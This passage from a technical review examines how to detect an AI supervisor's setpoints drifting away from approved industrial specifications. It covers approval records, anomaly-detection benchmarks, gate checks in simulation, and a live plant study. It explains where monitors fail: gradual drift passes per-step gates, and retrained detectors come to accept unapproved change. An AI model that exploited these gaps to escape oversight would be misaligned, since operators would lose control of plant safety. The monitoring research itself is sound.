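| New value | 81 °C | 82 °C |
| Time | 3 March, 14:05 | 21 April, 09:40 |
| Reason | Impurity in feed above 2% | Minor feed disturbance |
| Approval | No. 17: up to 81 °C while impurity is above 2%, ending 17 March | None in force |
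| Running total from 80 °C | +1 °C | +2 °C |

A separate program, which the AI can't modify, would make four checks at every write:

1. The writer is on the permitted list for the tag.
2. The old value matches the new value in the previous record. A gap means that someone changed the setpoint without leaving a record.
3. An approval is in force and covers the new value and the stated reason.
4. The running total, measured from the original approved value, is below the cumulative change limit.

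The first change passes all four checks. The second fails the third check, although it is only one degree and comes from an authorised account. It would also fail the fourth if the cumulative limit were 1.5 °C, but only experience in a working plant can show where to set such a limit.

The program would also compare every current setpoint with the approvals once a day, whether or not anyone had changed it. On 18 March, more than a month before the second change, it would find the reactor still set to 81 °C after the temporary approval had lapsed. An engineer could then lower the target or approve 81 °C for a new reason.

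People could not approve every write by hand. Luo and colleagues' chiller controller, for example, issued 3,456 values a day. So each approval would have to cover a range of values for a limited time, and the range should be no wider than the reason for the approval requires.

The program should check the reason especially carefully, because the AI writes it and a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any change. It should compare the reason with a measurement that the AI doesn't control, such as the impurity reading from the feed analyser. Even then, a faulty analyser could make an unnecessary increase look justified.

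Approved changes can also add up, as in the steam-temperature example. The running total would show the eighth request for one more degree as +8 °C, not +1 °C. This works only if engineers don't reset the total when they approve a new value. If they have a good reason to move the reference, such as new equipment, the record should keep the original value next to the new one.

A setpoint record wouldn't include the AI's notes and prompts, which may explain why its choices changed. If the plant saved both at each decision and stored their hash in the record, an investigator could later confirm that the saved text was what the model had received. Comparing the texts from 3 March and 21 April might then reveal a stored note such as "the reactor runs well at 81 °C", written while the feed was poor and still in use after the feed had recovered.

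## What benchmark studies of anomaly detection show

A setpoint record can't show that a sensor has started to read low or that a loop has become sluggish. Engineers can find such changes by monitoring the plant's measurements with a learned anomaly detector, which builds its model of normal operation from past data and doesn't require the control code or a list of permitted writers. Researchers compare these detectors on benchmarks, which are shared recordings with the attacks labeled.

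### From normal data to an alarm

Most learned detectors work in four steps:

1. Engineers train a model on data from normal operation, usually to predict the next sensor readings from the previous ones.
2. In use, the detector subtracts each prediction from the measurement to get the residual.
3. It combines the residuals of all the sensors into one score.
4. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, often the 99th percentile of the scores on normal data.

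The third step has to allow for sensors with different amounts of noise. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, use the score

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

where r is the list of residuals, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance in normal operation. With a single sensor, this is half the square of the deviation measured in standard deviations. If a thermometer's residuals normally vary by 0.2 °C, a residual of 0.6 °C scores 4.5. If they normally vary by 2 °C, the same residual scores only 0.045.

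A threshold at the 99th percentile raises false alarms on 1 percent of normal readings. At one reading a second, that adds up to about 14 minutes of false alarms a day, even if the plant never changes.

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack, with recall, the share of attack readings that the detector flags.

### The SWaT recordings

Many studies use recordings from SWaT, the water-treatment testbed also used in the attestation experiments. *ALGAN* (2023) describes an 11-day dataset of 946,722 records, taken once per second from 25 sensors and 26 actuators. The plant ran normally for the first seven days, and researchers launched 36 attacks during the last four.

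PLCs with fixed logic controlled the plant throughout the recordings, and no AI supervisor chose its setpoints. The recordings therefore contain no examples of a learning controller changing its behaviour, for good reasons or bad.

All but one of the attacks were also short. According to *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), the exception lasted 598 minutes and the others less than 30. In the version of the dataset used in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), attacks make up 12.14 percent of 449,920 test readings, or about 15 hours. The 598-minute attack accounts for about two thirds of that time, so a detector that misses it entirely can't reach a recall above about 34 percent. The 2021 paper shortened the attack to 550 seconds to remove the bias it causes, but many other studies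 keep it at full length.

Studies often use the WADI and HAI datasets alongside SWaT. WADI comes from a water-distribution testbed and covers 14 days of normal operation followed by two days with attacks. HAI comes from a testbed that combines boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment with a simulation of power generation, and it includes 50 attack scenarios.

### Measuring a shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

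An attacker can falsify sensor readings by amounts small enough to pass for noise. To detect this, *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Tarif and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the last 60 residuals together.

The digital twin is a set of linear equations fitted to normal data. At each step, it predicts the sensor readings from its estimate of the plant's state and the commands sent to the actuators. It then uses the residual, the difference between the measured and predicted readings, to correct that estimate before the next prediction.

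The detector compares the recent residuals with normal ones by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance that appears in the formula for detection delay. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = ∫ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) dx

If both are normal distributions, the integral has an exact solution:

D = ½ [tr(Σ⁻¹S) − n + mᵀΣ⁻¹m + ln(det Σ / det S)]

Here n is the number of sensors, m and S are the mean and covariance of the last 60 residuals, and Σ is the covariance in normal operation, when the mean is zero. The term with m increases when readings shift up or down. The terms with S respond to changes in how much the residuals vary and how they vary together.

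For example, suppose the residuals of two sensors normally have a correlation of 0.9, and an attacker substitutes uncorrelated values with the same spread. Each sensor looks normal by itself, but D rises to 3.4. A single sensor would have to shift by 2.6 standard deviations to produce the same value.

Kreso and colleagues fixed their detector's alarm threshold to give a 1 percent false alarm rate on attack-free data. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.832 on SWaT, compared with 0.825 for TranAD, a much larger neural network. In one attack on a tank level, the detector raised the alarm after 43.5 seconds and TranAD after 88. Each calculation took 0.12 milliseconds on a desktop processor, so the method might run on modest plant hardware.

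On WADI the F1 score was only 0.615. Kreso and colleagues attribute this partly to three attacks that moved readings by less than one standard deviation of the ordinary noise. The window size is likely another weakness, because 60 readings are too few to estimate how the 127 sensor channels they report for WADI vary together. The method adds a small constant to the covariance so that the formula still works, but D then depends partly on that constant.

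Like SCADMAN's simulation, this twin would track the plant as an AI supervisor moved it to a new target, because the twin receives the valve commands. D stays small as long as the linear equations still describe the plant. Kreso and colleagues expect false positives during severe changes of operating mode, so the twin might trigger an alarm for a sudden approved change but miss a slow, unapproved one.

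### Learning what is normal for each actuator state

A rising tank level is normal when the inlet valve is open but suspicious when it is closed. Woo and colleagues therefore build a separate description of normal behaviour for each combination of actuator states. They call the collection a contextual digital twin. Unlike the digital twins used to screen an AI's proposals before the plant carries them out, it doesn't simulate the plant's physics.

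The method divides each sensor's record into windows of 30 readings and computes 13 features for each window, such as the minimum, maximum, slope and variability. It groups windows with the same actuator states and similar features into modes. For each mode, it stores an envelope that runs from about the 0.5th to the 99.5th percentile of every feature.

A new window counts as normal if it lies inside or close enough to the envelope of any matching mode. Otherwise the detector raises an alarm. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then explains which relationship between sensor and actuator looks wrong. It classifies the window itself only in ambiguous cases, such as when the plant enters a combination of actuator states that wasn't in the training data.

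In the paper's worked example, an attacker forced a valve open and a tank overflowed. The language model identified the valve and a pump as the most likely places to look. This explanation is helpful, but one example can't show how often the explanations are right.

The next table compares the two detectors from 2026. The last column is an estimate based on the detectors' precision and recall and the share of attack data in each dataset.

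| Detector and dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | Normal data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreso and colleagues, SWaT | 0.910 | 0.766 | 0.832 | About 1.0% |
| Kreso and colleagues, WADI | 0.785 | 0.505 | 0.615 | About 0.8% |
| Woo and colleagues, SWaT | 0.962 | 0.831 | 0.892 | About 0.5% |
| Woo and colleagues, WADI | 0.897 | 0.431 | 0.583 | About 0.3% |
| Woo and colleagues, HAI | 0.901 | 0.618 | 0.733 | About 0.3% |

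Small differences between the two methods mean little, because Woo and colleagues count a whole window as an attack if any reading in it belongs to one. On WADI, both methods miss about half of the attack data or more. Woo and colleagues attribute this to the wide operating ranges of some WADI actuators, which split the normal data into many small groups and make the envelopes less reliable.

The envelopes include absolute levels, so they work as a fixed reference and would eventually flag a reactor's climb from 80 °C to 84 °C, whether or not engineers had approved it. In ambiguous cases, the language model would compare the new readings with descriptions of past behaviour, which do not include information about approvals.

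### Tests that last for months

These studies measure delays in seconds, and even the longest SWaT attack ended within ten hours. *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (2025) simulates two water networks over a much longer period, with six months of normal data for training and another six months for testing. If the test steps are evenly spaced, each episode of contamination lasts about ten days. Two sensors in each scenario also read 2 percent low from about the third month until the end.

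This experiment includes a lasting change that isn't an attack, which SWaT's labels don't provide. But the change comes from a faulty sensor, not from a controller whose decisions depend on its earlier ones. The sensor error also appears all at once, so the test is closer to a single step in a setpoint than to a gradual climb. The researchers removed the long-term trend from the data and kept a weekly pattern.

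None of these datasets therefore tests a detector on a controller that changes the plant gradually over weeks.

### Concept drift

Machine-learning researchers use the term concept drift for a change over time in the relationship that a model has learned. Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define it as

P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, Y)

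where X is the data and Y the correct label, here "normal" or "abnormal". In virtual drift, only the frequency of different readings, P(X), changes. In real drift, the correct label for a given reading, P(Y|X), changes.

Suppose an AI supervisor starts running a reactor at 84 °C more often. This is virtual drift, since the readings change while the approved temperature stays the same. If engineers then install a new catalyst and approve 84 °C, the correct label for that temperature also changes, which is real drift. The detector receives the temperatures but not the approval, so it can't distinguish the two cases when their data are identical, as change-detection theory predicts.

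If engineers freeze the detector, it will flag legitimate changes such as a new catalyst, and operators may learn to ignore its alarms. Engineers can instead retrain it on recent data, but it will then classify whatever has become usual as normal, including a recurring pattern in the AI's control actions that nobody approved.

Retraining on a longer history doesn't necessarily prevent this. With envelopes like those of Woo and colleagues, a feature's upper limit excludes only the highest 0.5 percent of the data. If the training set contains a year at 80 °C and two days at 84 °C, those two days make up slightly more than 0.5 percent, so they would either raise the upper limit or form a separate normal mode.

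### How adaptive detectors choose when to update

Moriano and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on adaptive detectors published between 2013 and November 2023. They distinguish blind updating, which happens on a schedule, from informed updating, which happens only after a signal.

A blind detector might retrain every day on the last 30 days of data. Its reference then rolls forward with the data, so it has the same weakness as a CUSUM test against a recent average.

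An informed detector might update when its errors increase or when the distribution of the data changes. Counting errors requires correct labels, which a working plant rarely has. Monitoring the distribution doesn't require labels, but it is risky when an AI controls the plant. If the AI began to run the reactor hotter, the change in temperature could trigger an update that makes the detector accept the higher temperature. The review covers a method by Yasaei and colleagues that updates when the distribution changes, which they tested on data from a wastewater plant with artificial anomalies.

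Some methods adapt only the threshold. According to the review, Nakayama and colleagues adjust theirs to the rolling median of past residuals, which makes their detector more tolerant of gradual change. This tolerance reduces false alarms as equipment ages but would also hide gradual drift caused by a controller.

A person can provide the missing judgement. In *DAICS* (2020), a technician reviews the alarms, and the system learns from those the technician identifies as normal operation. On SWaT, this reduced false alarms from 1,251 to 645. But the technician still had to deal with an average of 6.6 an hour, in a plant much smaller than most working ones. At that rate, a tired technician could easily approve gradual drift along with harmless changes.

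The evidence for adaptive detectors in working conditions is limited. Researchers tested 32 of the 47 methods offline on stored data, and Moriano and colleagues found none that addressed how to protect the detector itself from attack. Contaminated training data are one such risk. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector's robustness to contaminated data depends strongly on its model and can't be predicted from its performance on clean data.

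### Frozen and updated references on later data

Shi and colleagues tested detectors on later data from the same plant. For SWaT, this data came from only days after the training period. They used stored residuals from five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI, for 15 detector-dataset combinations, and left the detectors unchanged.

On SWaT, Shi and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1 percent of the normal training data. In the later recording, the same thresholds flagged between 78 and 80 percent of normal readings for four of the five detectors, but only 1.3 percent for GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal operation. The plant's normal behaviour had changed enough within days to make most of the detectors' baselines useless. The researchers couldn't identify the physical cause.

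By contrast, Kreso and colleagues' results imply that their fixed threshold flagged only about 1 percent of normal SWaT readings. This may be because their twin corrects its state after each measurement, which could keep residuals small as conditions change. The studies also report different results for TranAD. It scored well in Kreso and colleagues' comparison, but when Shi and colleagues applied their own score to its residuals, that score separated SWaT attacks from normal operation no better than chance.

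Scoring rules can create large differences of this kind. A common rule, point adjustment, credits a detector with catching an entire attack if it flags any reading during the attack. One chance alarm during SWaT's longest attack would count as almost 36,000 correct detections. Shi and colleagues don't use this rule, and they cite earlier research that found it can inflate results.

They then compared the fixed reference with one refitted every hour on 12 hours of data ending one hour earlier. A guard paused refitting when there were unusually many alarms. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

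| Detector and dataset | AUC with fixed reference | Change after updating |
|---|---|---|
| GDN on WADI | 0.450 | +0.335 |
| FuSAGNet on SWaT | 0.848 | +0.073 |
| GDN on SWaT | 0.814 | −0.012 |
| NSIBF on WADI | 0.886 | −0.063 |
| GeCo on SWaT | 0.887 | −0.369 |

Updating greatly improved some detectors but made others much worse. Always updating raised the average AUC across all 15 combinations only slightly, from 0.751 to 0.759.

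Updating selectively worked better. Shi and colleagues updated the reference only if a detector's typical score was more than ten times its expected normal level, which raised the average AUC to 0.809. However, they made this comparison using the complete recording, which an operator wouldn't have when deciding whether to update. In a small trial on batch chemical processes, updating helped in only 5 of the 17 recordings that met this threshold.

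The rule also doesn't show why the scores rose. Shi and colleagues point out that a sustained attack can raise them too, so a recommendation to update is only a reason to investigate.

A detector that is regularly refitted can start to treat abnormal behaviour as normal, as happened with SWaT's longest attack. When Shi and colleagues refitted GDN's reference every hour without the guard, its AUC fell from 0.814 to 0.771, because part of the ten-hour attack had entered the 12-hour reference. With the guard, which pauses refitting when there is a burst of alarms, the AUC recovered to 0.802. But a reactor that warms by 0.005 °C a day would change by only 0.0025 °C in 12 hours, which would probably not set off the alarms the guard needs.

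Improving the model of normal operation doesn't reliably help either. In a further test on HAI, Shi and colleagues reduced GDN's prediction error on normal data by 27.3 percent. With a threshold chosen to give 1 percent false positives, the original detector caught 67.1 percent of attack readings. The improved one caught 50.4 percent with a newly fitted reference and 72.1 percent with the old one. An engineer who updates both the model and the reference could therefore make detection worse while lowering the prediction error.

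### Labels for attacks but not for sanctioned change

Shi and colleagues counted the 80 percent of normal SWaT readings as false positives because no attack was under way, which is correct by the benchmark's labels. But the detectors had found a real change in the data, and an engineer looking for drift by an AI controller might want to know about it. A detector that adapted to every change except an attack, without raising an alarm, would score better on the benchmark.

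SWaT, WADI and HAI label data as either attack or normal operation. In the reactor example, no intruder was involved, so the target of 81 °C would be labelled normal both while the feed was poor and afterwards. Labelling the later period an attack would also be wrong, because the AI was authorised to write the setpoint and may have had no harmful aim.

An F1 score on these datasets therefore does not measure how often a detector would flag sanctioned adaptation or miss unsanctioned drift. To measure that, researchers would need recordings of a plant under an AI supervisor, long enough for the supervisor's behavior to change. They would also need a record of the reason for each change and any approval, so that they could label it as sanctioned adaptation or unsanctioned drift.

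## What simulations of AI supervisors show

The standard benchmarks include no plant supervised by an AI, so the nearest evidence comes from simulations. Simulations also let researchers run the same hour with and without the AI, which a working plant rarely allows. Rosenthal's distillation study, a single-author preprint from July 2026, makes this comparison in detail, but it covers one simulated column and relies mainly on one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most of its evidence comes from one-hour runs with 12 decisions each, so any drift they show happens within an hour, not over months.

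### Four ways to run one column

The column is a standard test case with 40 stages. The lighter component must make up 99 percent of the top product and only 1 percent of the bottom product. The two products are hard to control separately because an adjustment that purifies one also affects the other.

Rosenthal compared four configurations:

- PID loops hold both compositions at the operator's fixed targets.
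- Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the PID loops. It uses a linear model of the column to predict the effect of possible adjustments, and picks the best ones. The targets stay fixed.
- A language-model supervisor chooses new targets every five minutes, and the MPC carries them out.
- The same supervisor and MPC run with a gate that tests each proposal first.

The simulations compare MPC alone, MPC with the supervisor, and MPC with both the supervisor and the gate to show what each addition contributes. The score is the integrated absolute error, which adds up the gap between the products and the specification over time. A gap of 0.01 (one percentage point) that lasted 60 minutes would score 0.6.

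### Where the supervisor helped and where it did harm

The supervisor did well when the column started far from its specification and had to reach it. Across 16 combinations of feed flow and feed composition, the 95th-percentile error was 58.6 with the supervisor and 162.1 with MPC alone. Rosenthal's explanation is that a linear model fits the column poorly in these conditions, while the supervisor can revise its targets along the way. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because about 416 of the 800 runs on this task failed and the comparison presumably covers only the rest. The study also didn't include a nonlinear MPC, which might have narrowed the gap.

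The result reversed when the column started on specification and the feed then changed. The 95th-percentile error was 3.90 with the supervisor, about ten times the 0.38 with MPC alone. A second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, also did worse than MPC on this task, but only by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.

In a smaller test, the supervisor set targets for PID loops instead of MPC. The loops performed worse with the supervisor than with fixed targets for all four feed disturbances. When the feed flow rose by 20 percent, for example, the median error was 1.02 with the supervisor and 0.33 with fixed targets.

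Comparing the supervisor with fixed targets under the same disturbances shows whether its changes were justified, which the attack labels in SWaT don't. The fixed targets gave better results, so the supervisor's changes were, on balance, unjustified adaptation.

### How the supervisor abandoned the specification

The worst errors followed a pattern much like the reactor example. At one operating point with a high feed flow, the flow rose by another 20 percent and the bottom product became less pure. In 6 of 10 runs, the supervisor treated the disturbed composition as the new specification and proposed it as the next target. The composition slipped further, and the supervisor again proposed the worse composition as the target. In one run without the gate, the lighter component in the bottom product rose from 1 percent to 69 percent.

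If x_t is the measured composition and r_t the target, the supervisor should have kept r_t at 0.01. Instead it chose roughly

r_{t+1} = x_t

This is a rolling reference, but inside the controller instead of the detector.

The same thing happened with the top product at another operating point. In 5 of 10 runs, the supervisor lowered the purity target as the purity fell, until the column stopped working properly. It openly described what it was doing in its written reasons, so a reviewer with the specification at hand could have noticed.

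Rosenthal traces the pattern to an ambiguous prompt, which told the model to minimise the integrated absolute error without saying what the error should be measured against. The model could interpret this as holding the specification or as staying close to the plant's current state. Random sampling apparently determined which interpretation it followed in a given run.

### What the gate does

The gate tests each proposal in a simulation before the column receives it:

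1. It copies the current state of the column.
2. It simulates the next 30 minutes with the proposed targets, assuming that the feed stays as it is.
3. It compares the simulated path with nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuator ranges.
4. If the path stays within all nine, the gate admits the proposal. Otherwise it substitutes the last target it accepted. If it hasn't accepted one yet, the run ends.
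5. When it blocks a proposal, it logs the limit that failed, the margin for each of the nine limits, the rejected proposal and the substitute.

Unlike the learned anomaly detectors, the gate has no trained component. Anyone with the simulation, the limits and the numerical tolerance can reproduce its results.

At the operating point where the bottom product drifted, the gate reduced the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77, which means the average gap over an hour fell from about 0.19 to 0.013. Where the top product drifted, the error fell from 9.5 to 0.60. In the runs that Rosenthal checked, though, the column never got back to within 0.001 of the specification before the hour ended, with or without the gate.

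### Why checking one proposal at a time misses the onset

The gate tests whether the column would stay within its limits for 30 minutes if the target stayed at r_t. The harm comes from later targets (r_{t+1}, r_{t+2} and so on), which the simulation leaves out.

Suppose the supervisor raises the impurity target for the bottom product by 0.4 percentage points at each decision, and the column meets each new target exactly. The specification is 1 percent and the gate's limit is 3 percent, as in the study.

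| Proposal | Target | Margin to the limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0 points | Admit |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.6 points | Admit |
| 3 | 1.8% | 1.2 points | Admit |
| 4 | 2.2% | 0.8 points | Admit |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.4 points | Admit |
| 6 | 3.0% | 0 | Admit |
| 7 | 3.4% | −0.4 points | Block |

By the time the gate intervenes, the product contains three times the specified impurity, and the substitute target is 3.0 percent. The real runs followed this course: the early proposals passed with all nine margins positive, and the gate blocked only the later ones.

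Substituting the original specification may not work at such a late stage. In a first round of tests, the gate blocked seven of the supervisor's own attempts to return to the specification because the simulated return broke a limit, for example by requiring a negative flow. This didn't happen when Rosenthal repeated the tests, so it may be uncommon. A gradual return might avoid the problem, though the study didn't test one.

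The gate could also simulate the supervisor's future decisions, but it would have to call the language model at every simulated step and repeat the whole simulation many times because the model's answers vary. The simulation would still cover only 30 minutes, so it would miss the catalyst wear caused by running a reactor a degree too hot, which builds up over months.

In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend a further check for slow setpoint ramps, comparing the plant's actual path with its predicted path during the ramp. This would detect a stuck valve or a wrong model but, like SCADMAN, would miss a bad target that the plant follows accurately.

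A cumulative change limit addresses the sequence more directly. If the target could move no more than 0.5 points from the specification, the third proposal in the table would fail. Joo and Kim built such a limit, set at 3 °C, into the guard on their real air-handling plant.

### What the 590 interventions were

In a larger test, Rosenthal ran the gated supervisor 200 times at four operating points. The gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590 (32 percent).

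Most of these blocks had little to do with the supervisor. In 534 cases, the simulated top product exceeded 99 percent purity, which was both the specification and the gate's upper limit. Any overshoot therefore triggered a block, and after a change in the feed, the MPC typically settled between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points too high. At one operating point where the supervisor had behaved well without the gate, the gate rejected the specification itself at the first decision, which immediately ended all 50 runs there.

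The study also sorts the same 590 blocks by their effect:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced an off-specification proposal with the specification | 318 |
| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run because there was no substitute | 51 |

At least 262 of the 318 corrections must be among the 534 blocks at the purity limit, because only 56 blocks had any other trigger (318 − 56 = 262).

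The gate's corrections reduced error. After a 20 percent drop in feed flow at normal conditions, for instance, the median error was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it. But most of the corrections were accidental. The gate blocked bad proposals because the top product was a tiny fraction too pure, and it blocked good proposals for the same reason. Rosenthal recommends setting the specification slightly inside the limit, which the study didn't test. This would remove most of the needless blocks, but it might also remove many of the accidental corrections.

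### Reading a gate log for drift

The number of blocks is a poor measure of drift. At normal conditions, the gate blocked 110 of 120 proposals under each of three disturbances, including one where every blocked proposal was the specification itself. It blocked only 23 of 120 at the point where the supervisor tended to abandon the specification, so an auditor who ranked the runs by blocks would start with the wrong ones.

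The signed margins are more useful. For an upper limit L,

margin = L − highest simulated value

A positive margin is the room left before the limit, and a negative one is the size of the breach. In the example with 0.4-point steps, the margin shrinks at every decision after the first while the verdict stays the same. A CUSUM test could add up how far each margin falls below the original 2.0 points. With a slack of 0.2 and a threshold of 1.0, its totals after the first four proposals would be 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.8, so it would raise an alarm at the fourth, 15 minutes before the gate's first block. Rosenthal plotted the margins for one run but didn't test an alarm based on them.

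Such a monitor would need the margins of admitted proposals as well as blocked ones, because all proposals during the onset are admitted. It should also track the margin for each limit separately. In this column, the margin for the top product is close to zero even when nothing is wrong, so a monitor that used only the smallest of the nine margins could miss a shrinking margin for the bottom product.

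A shrinking margin doesn't identify the cause, because either the supervisor's choices or a change in the feed can reduce it. The gate could simulate each decision twice, once with the proposed target and once with the approved one. If both margins fell, the feed would be the more likely cause, but if only the proposed target's margin fell, the supervisor's choice would be responsible. The comparison would still miss the effect of the supervisor's earlier targets, which have already changed the column from which both simulations start.

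Margins from a real plant would also be less exact. In the study, the gate simulates an exact copy of the simulated column, whereas a model of real equipment always has some error. That error would probably mask offsets of 0.004 percentage points. As heat exchangers foul, the model's margins could drift away from the true ones even if the supervisor changed nothing.

### Why the prompt belongs in the baseline

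Rosenthal then added one line to the prompt to remove the ambiguity. The model and the disturbance stayed the same, and the gate was off.

| | Original prompt | Original prompt with gate | Added line, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the bottom target drifted | 6 of 10 | Not reported | 0 of 10 |
| Median error at that operating point | 6.40 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Runs in which the top target drifted | 5 of 10 | Not reported | 0 of 10 |
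| Median error at that operating point | 2.41 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The added line worked better than the gate in these cases because it prevented the drift from starting. The sample is small, but a drop from 6 of 10 runs to 0 of 10 would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.011). Only DeepSeek's model received the new prompt, so other models might respond differently.

A baseline of the model's weights and the surrounding code would have been the same for both versions. Conversely, if someone deleted that line while tidying up the prompt, the supervisor might start following the plant again, and the historian would contain only a series of authorised setpoint changes. Engineers should therefore store the approved prompt and check the running prompt against it word for word.

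The saved prompt and settings may not describe what the model did. Rosenthal's requests switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, but the hosting company's software left it on. The mismatch was visible in the replies, so a plant needs to log replies as well as requests.

Vyas and colleagues recommend replaying a set of recorded fault scenarios whenever the model changes. They would judge the new version by whether its actions pass the external check, since two models can word the same decision differently. Engineers could do the same after a change to the prompt, with a few precautions:

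- They should include difficult scenarios. At a third operating point, the supervisor never abandoned the specification with either prompt.
- They should compare the targets with the specification as well as checking the gate's verdict, because the gate admits the onset.
- They should repeat each scenario many times. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, ten replays would miss it about 35 percent of the time.

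### Notes that change from season to season

A supervisor that learns from experience can't keep its whole prompt fixed, and operators want some adaptation. Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) report in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* that language-model agents managed farming tasks better than reinforcement-learning agents when the weather pattern changed.

In *Mímir*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a supervisor whose notes change over much longer periods. It decides once a day how much water to give a field. They tested it in simulation with recorded weather and field data from Michigan, Texas and Colorado. The language model's weights never change, but if the same kind of mistake keeps recurring, a program adds a short written principle to the context for later decisions. This is functional self-modification by design, but the notes can't alter the soil model, the scoring rule or the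 maximum amount of water.

Each principle has a version number, a trigger, any exceptions, the evidence behind it and a field showing whether it is active. These fields make a golden baseline practical even for a memory that is supposed to change, because a reviewer can see when and why each principle appeared and can switch it off.

Removing the notes raised the control cost from 103.0 to 157.5 and water use from 3.40 to 4.41 mm. The control cost combines irrigation, water shortage in the soil, runoff and drainage. The preprint doesn't give the weights for these four parts, so outsiders can't recalculate the cost.

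The system also simulates each proposal 24 hours ahead. Removing this check raised the cost from 149.5 to 730.5, apparently because the supervisor gave the crops too little water. This test used a different part of the data from the test of the notes, so the two increases can't be compared. But the check, like the column's gate, covers too short a period. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the soil holds 19.7 mm of water, the crop uses 3.8 mm a day, and plants wilt at 10.5 mm. The supervisor first proposes 8 mm of irrigation, then 4 mm, and finally none, because the soil would still be wet enough the next day. With no rain and the same daily use, the soil would hold 15.9 mm after one day, 12.1 mm after two and 8.3 mm after three. The check would presumably lead to irrigation before the third day, but only once the soil was within a day of the wilting point.

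In a separate test over nine consecutive seasons in Colorado, the yearly cost peaked at 272 in the fifth season. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of stable operation, but don't claim that every new note was an improvement. A season's cost can't show whether a new note helped, because it also depends on the weather.

A paired simulation could separate the two. Let J(e, m) be the cost, or the water use, of season e with the set of notes m. The effect of all the changes since the approved notes m₀ is then

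D_e = J(e, m_e) − J(e, m₀)

where m_e is the set in use that season. Both terms use the same weather and the same starting conditions, so a steadily growing difference in water use would point to the notes. The cost would indicate whether the change helped. An operator with a good enough simulation could run this comparison whenever the notes change, as long as someone keeps the original set.

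## Live runs of an AI agent on a real air-handling plant

Researchers can repeatedly restart a simulated plant from the same state, and its sensors read correctly unless someone programs an error. Real equipment has neither advantage, and few researchers have let a language model control it. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* identifies only two real-building deployments among 15 papers on control, both from one programme. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) describe a generative model that chose temperature setpoints in a working office from sensor data, past data and the occupants' feedback. They report energy savings of up to 47.9 percent and better comfort, but neither result shows whether the model's choices drifted.

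In Joo and Kim's study at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, AI agents changed setpoints on a working plant, and a separate program logged every command it received, including those it refused. The log makes the study useful for comparing what the agents did with what they reported.

### The plant and the agents

The plant supplies a test chamber with the very dry air that industrial dry rooms require. Battery factories use such rooms, and this kind of air conditioning accounts for about 43 percent of the energy used to make battery cells, according to *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins* (Joo, Han and colleagues, 2026).

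Incoming air is cooled, then mixes with air returning from the chamber. The mixture passes through a rotating wheel of moisture-absorbing material, which dries it to a frost point of about −40 °C. Roughly two thirds of the dried air goes through a cooling coil, heaters and a humidifier and into the chamber. Electric heaters warm the rest to about 130 °C, and it flows back through the wheel to remove the collected moisture. A PLC controls the equipment, all of which is commercial. A server next to the plant logs all points about every 15 seconds.

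Changing operating modes and inaccurate sensors make the plant harder to monitor. The operators routinely switch off the drying wheel, which raises the dew point in the chamber to about +5 °C. A detector that compared the dew point with one stored value would raise an alarm each time, so the baseline has to specify the operating mode. The dew-point sensors are accurate only to within 2 °C in the range that matters, and another sensor inside the chamber reads so high that the researchers ignore it.

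Two language models controlled the plant in separate runs. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters, did both tasks described below. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI, did one of them. The agents learned about the plant either from a description of about 45,000 characters in the prompt or by looking up entries with query tools.

### One route for every command

The agents could write to the plant only through a program that Joo and Kim call an invariant safety layer, because its code was the same in every run. It checked each command in this order:

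1. The setpoint is on the list allowed for the run.
2. The new value is within the permitted range.
3. No person has written to the plant recently.
4. The change respects the plant's limits on absolute value, step size, change per hour and cumulative change, and enough time has passed since the last one.

If a command passed, the program wrote the value, read it back from the plant to confirm that it had arrived, and logged the command. It logged refused commands too.

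Independent checks on AI controllers are not new. DeepMind (2018) described a cooling system for Google's data centres that checked the AI's actions against the operators' constraints before the local control system checked them again. *OperAItor (2026)*, a framework for testing agents on a simulated chemical plant, compares five validation set-ups, including fixed admissibility checks.

The cumulative limit matters most for drift because it takes earlier changes into account. *ThermoLLM*, by contrast, checks that each cooling setpoint is between 23.25 and 30 °C, so a setpoint could rise from the bottom of that range to the top in small steps and pass every time.

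There are two natural ways to define such a limit. If s₀ is the starting setpoint, s_t the current one and L the limit, the program can restrict the net distance from the start,

|s_t − s₀| ≤ L

or the sum of all the movements so far,

|s₁ − s₀| + |s₂ − s₁| + … + |s_t − s_{t−1}| ≤ L

In one live run, the agent raised a humidity setpoint from 5 to 6 percent and then lowered it to 5.5 percent. The setpoint's net change was 0.5 percentage points, and its total movement was 1.5. Net change is the better measure for detecting drift because it doesn't penalise a controller for correcting itself. Joo and Kim don't say which measure their program uses.

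### What the agents did in 14 runs

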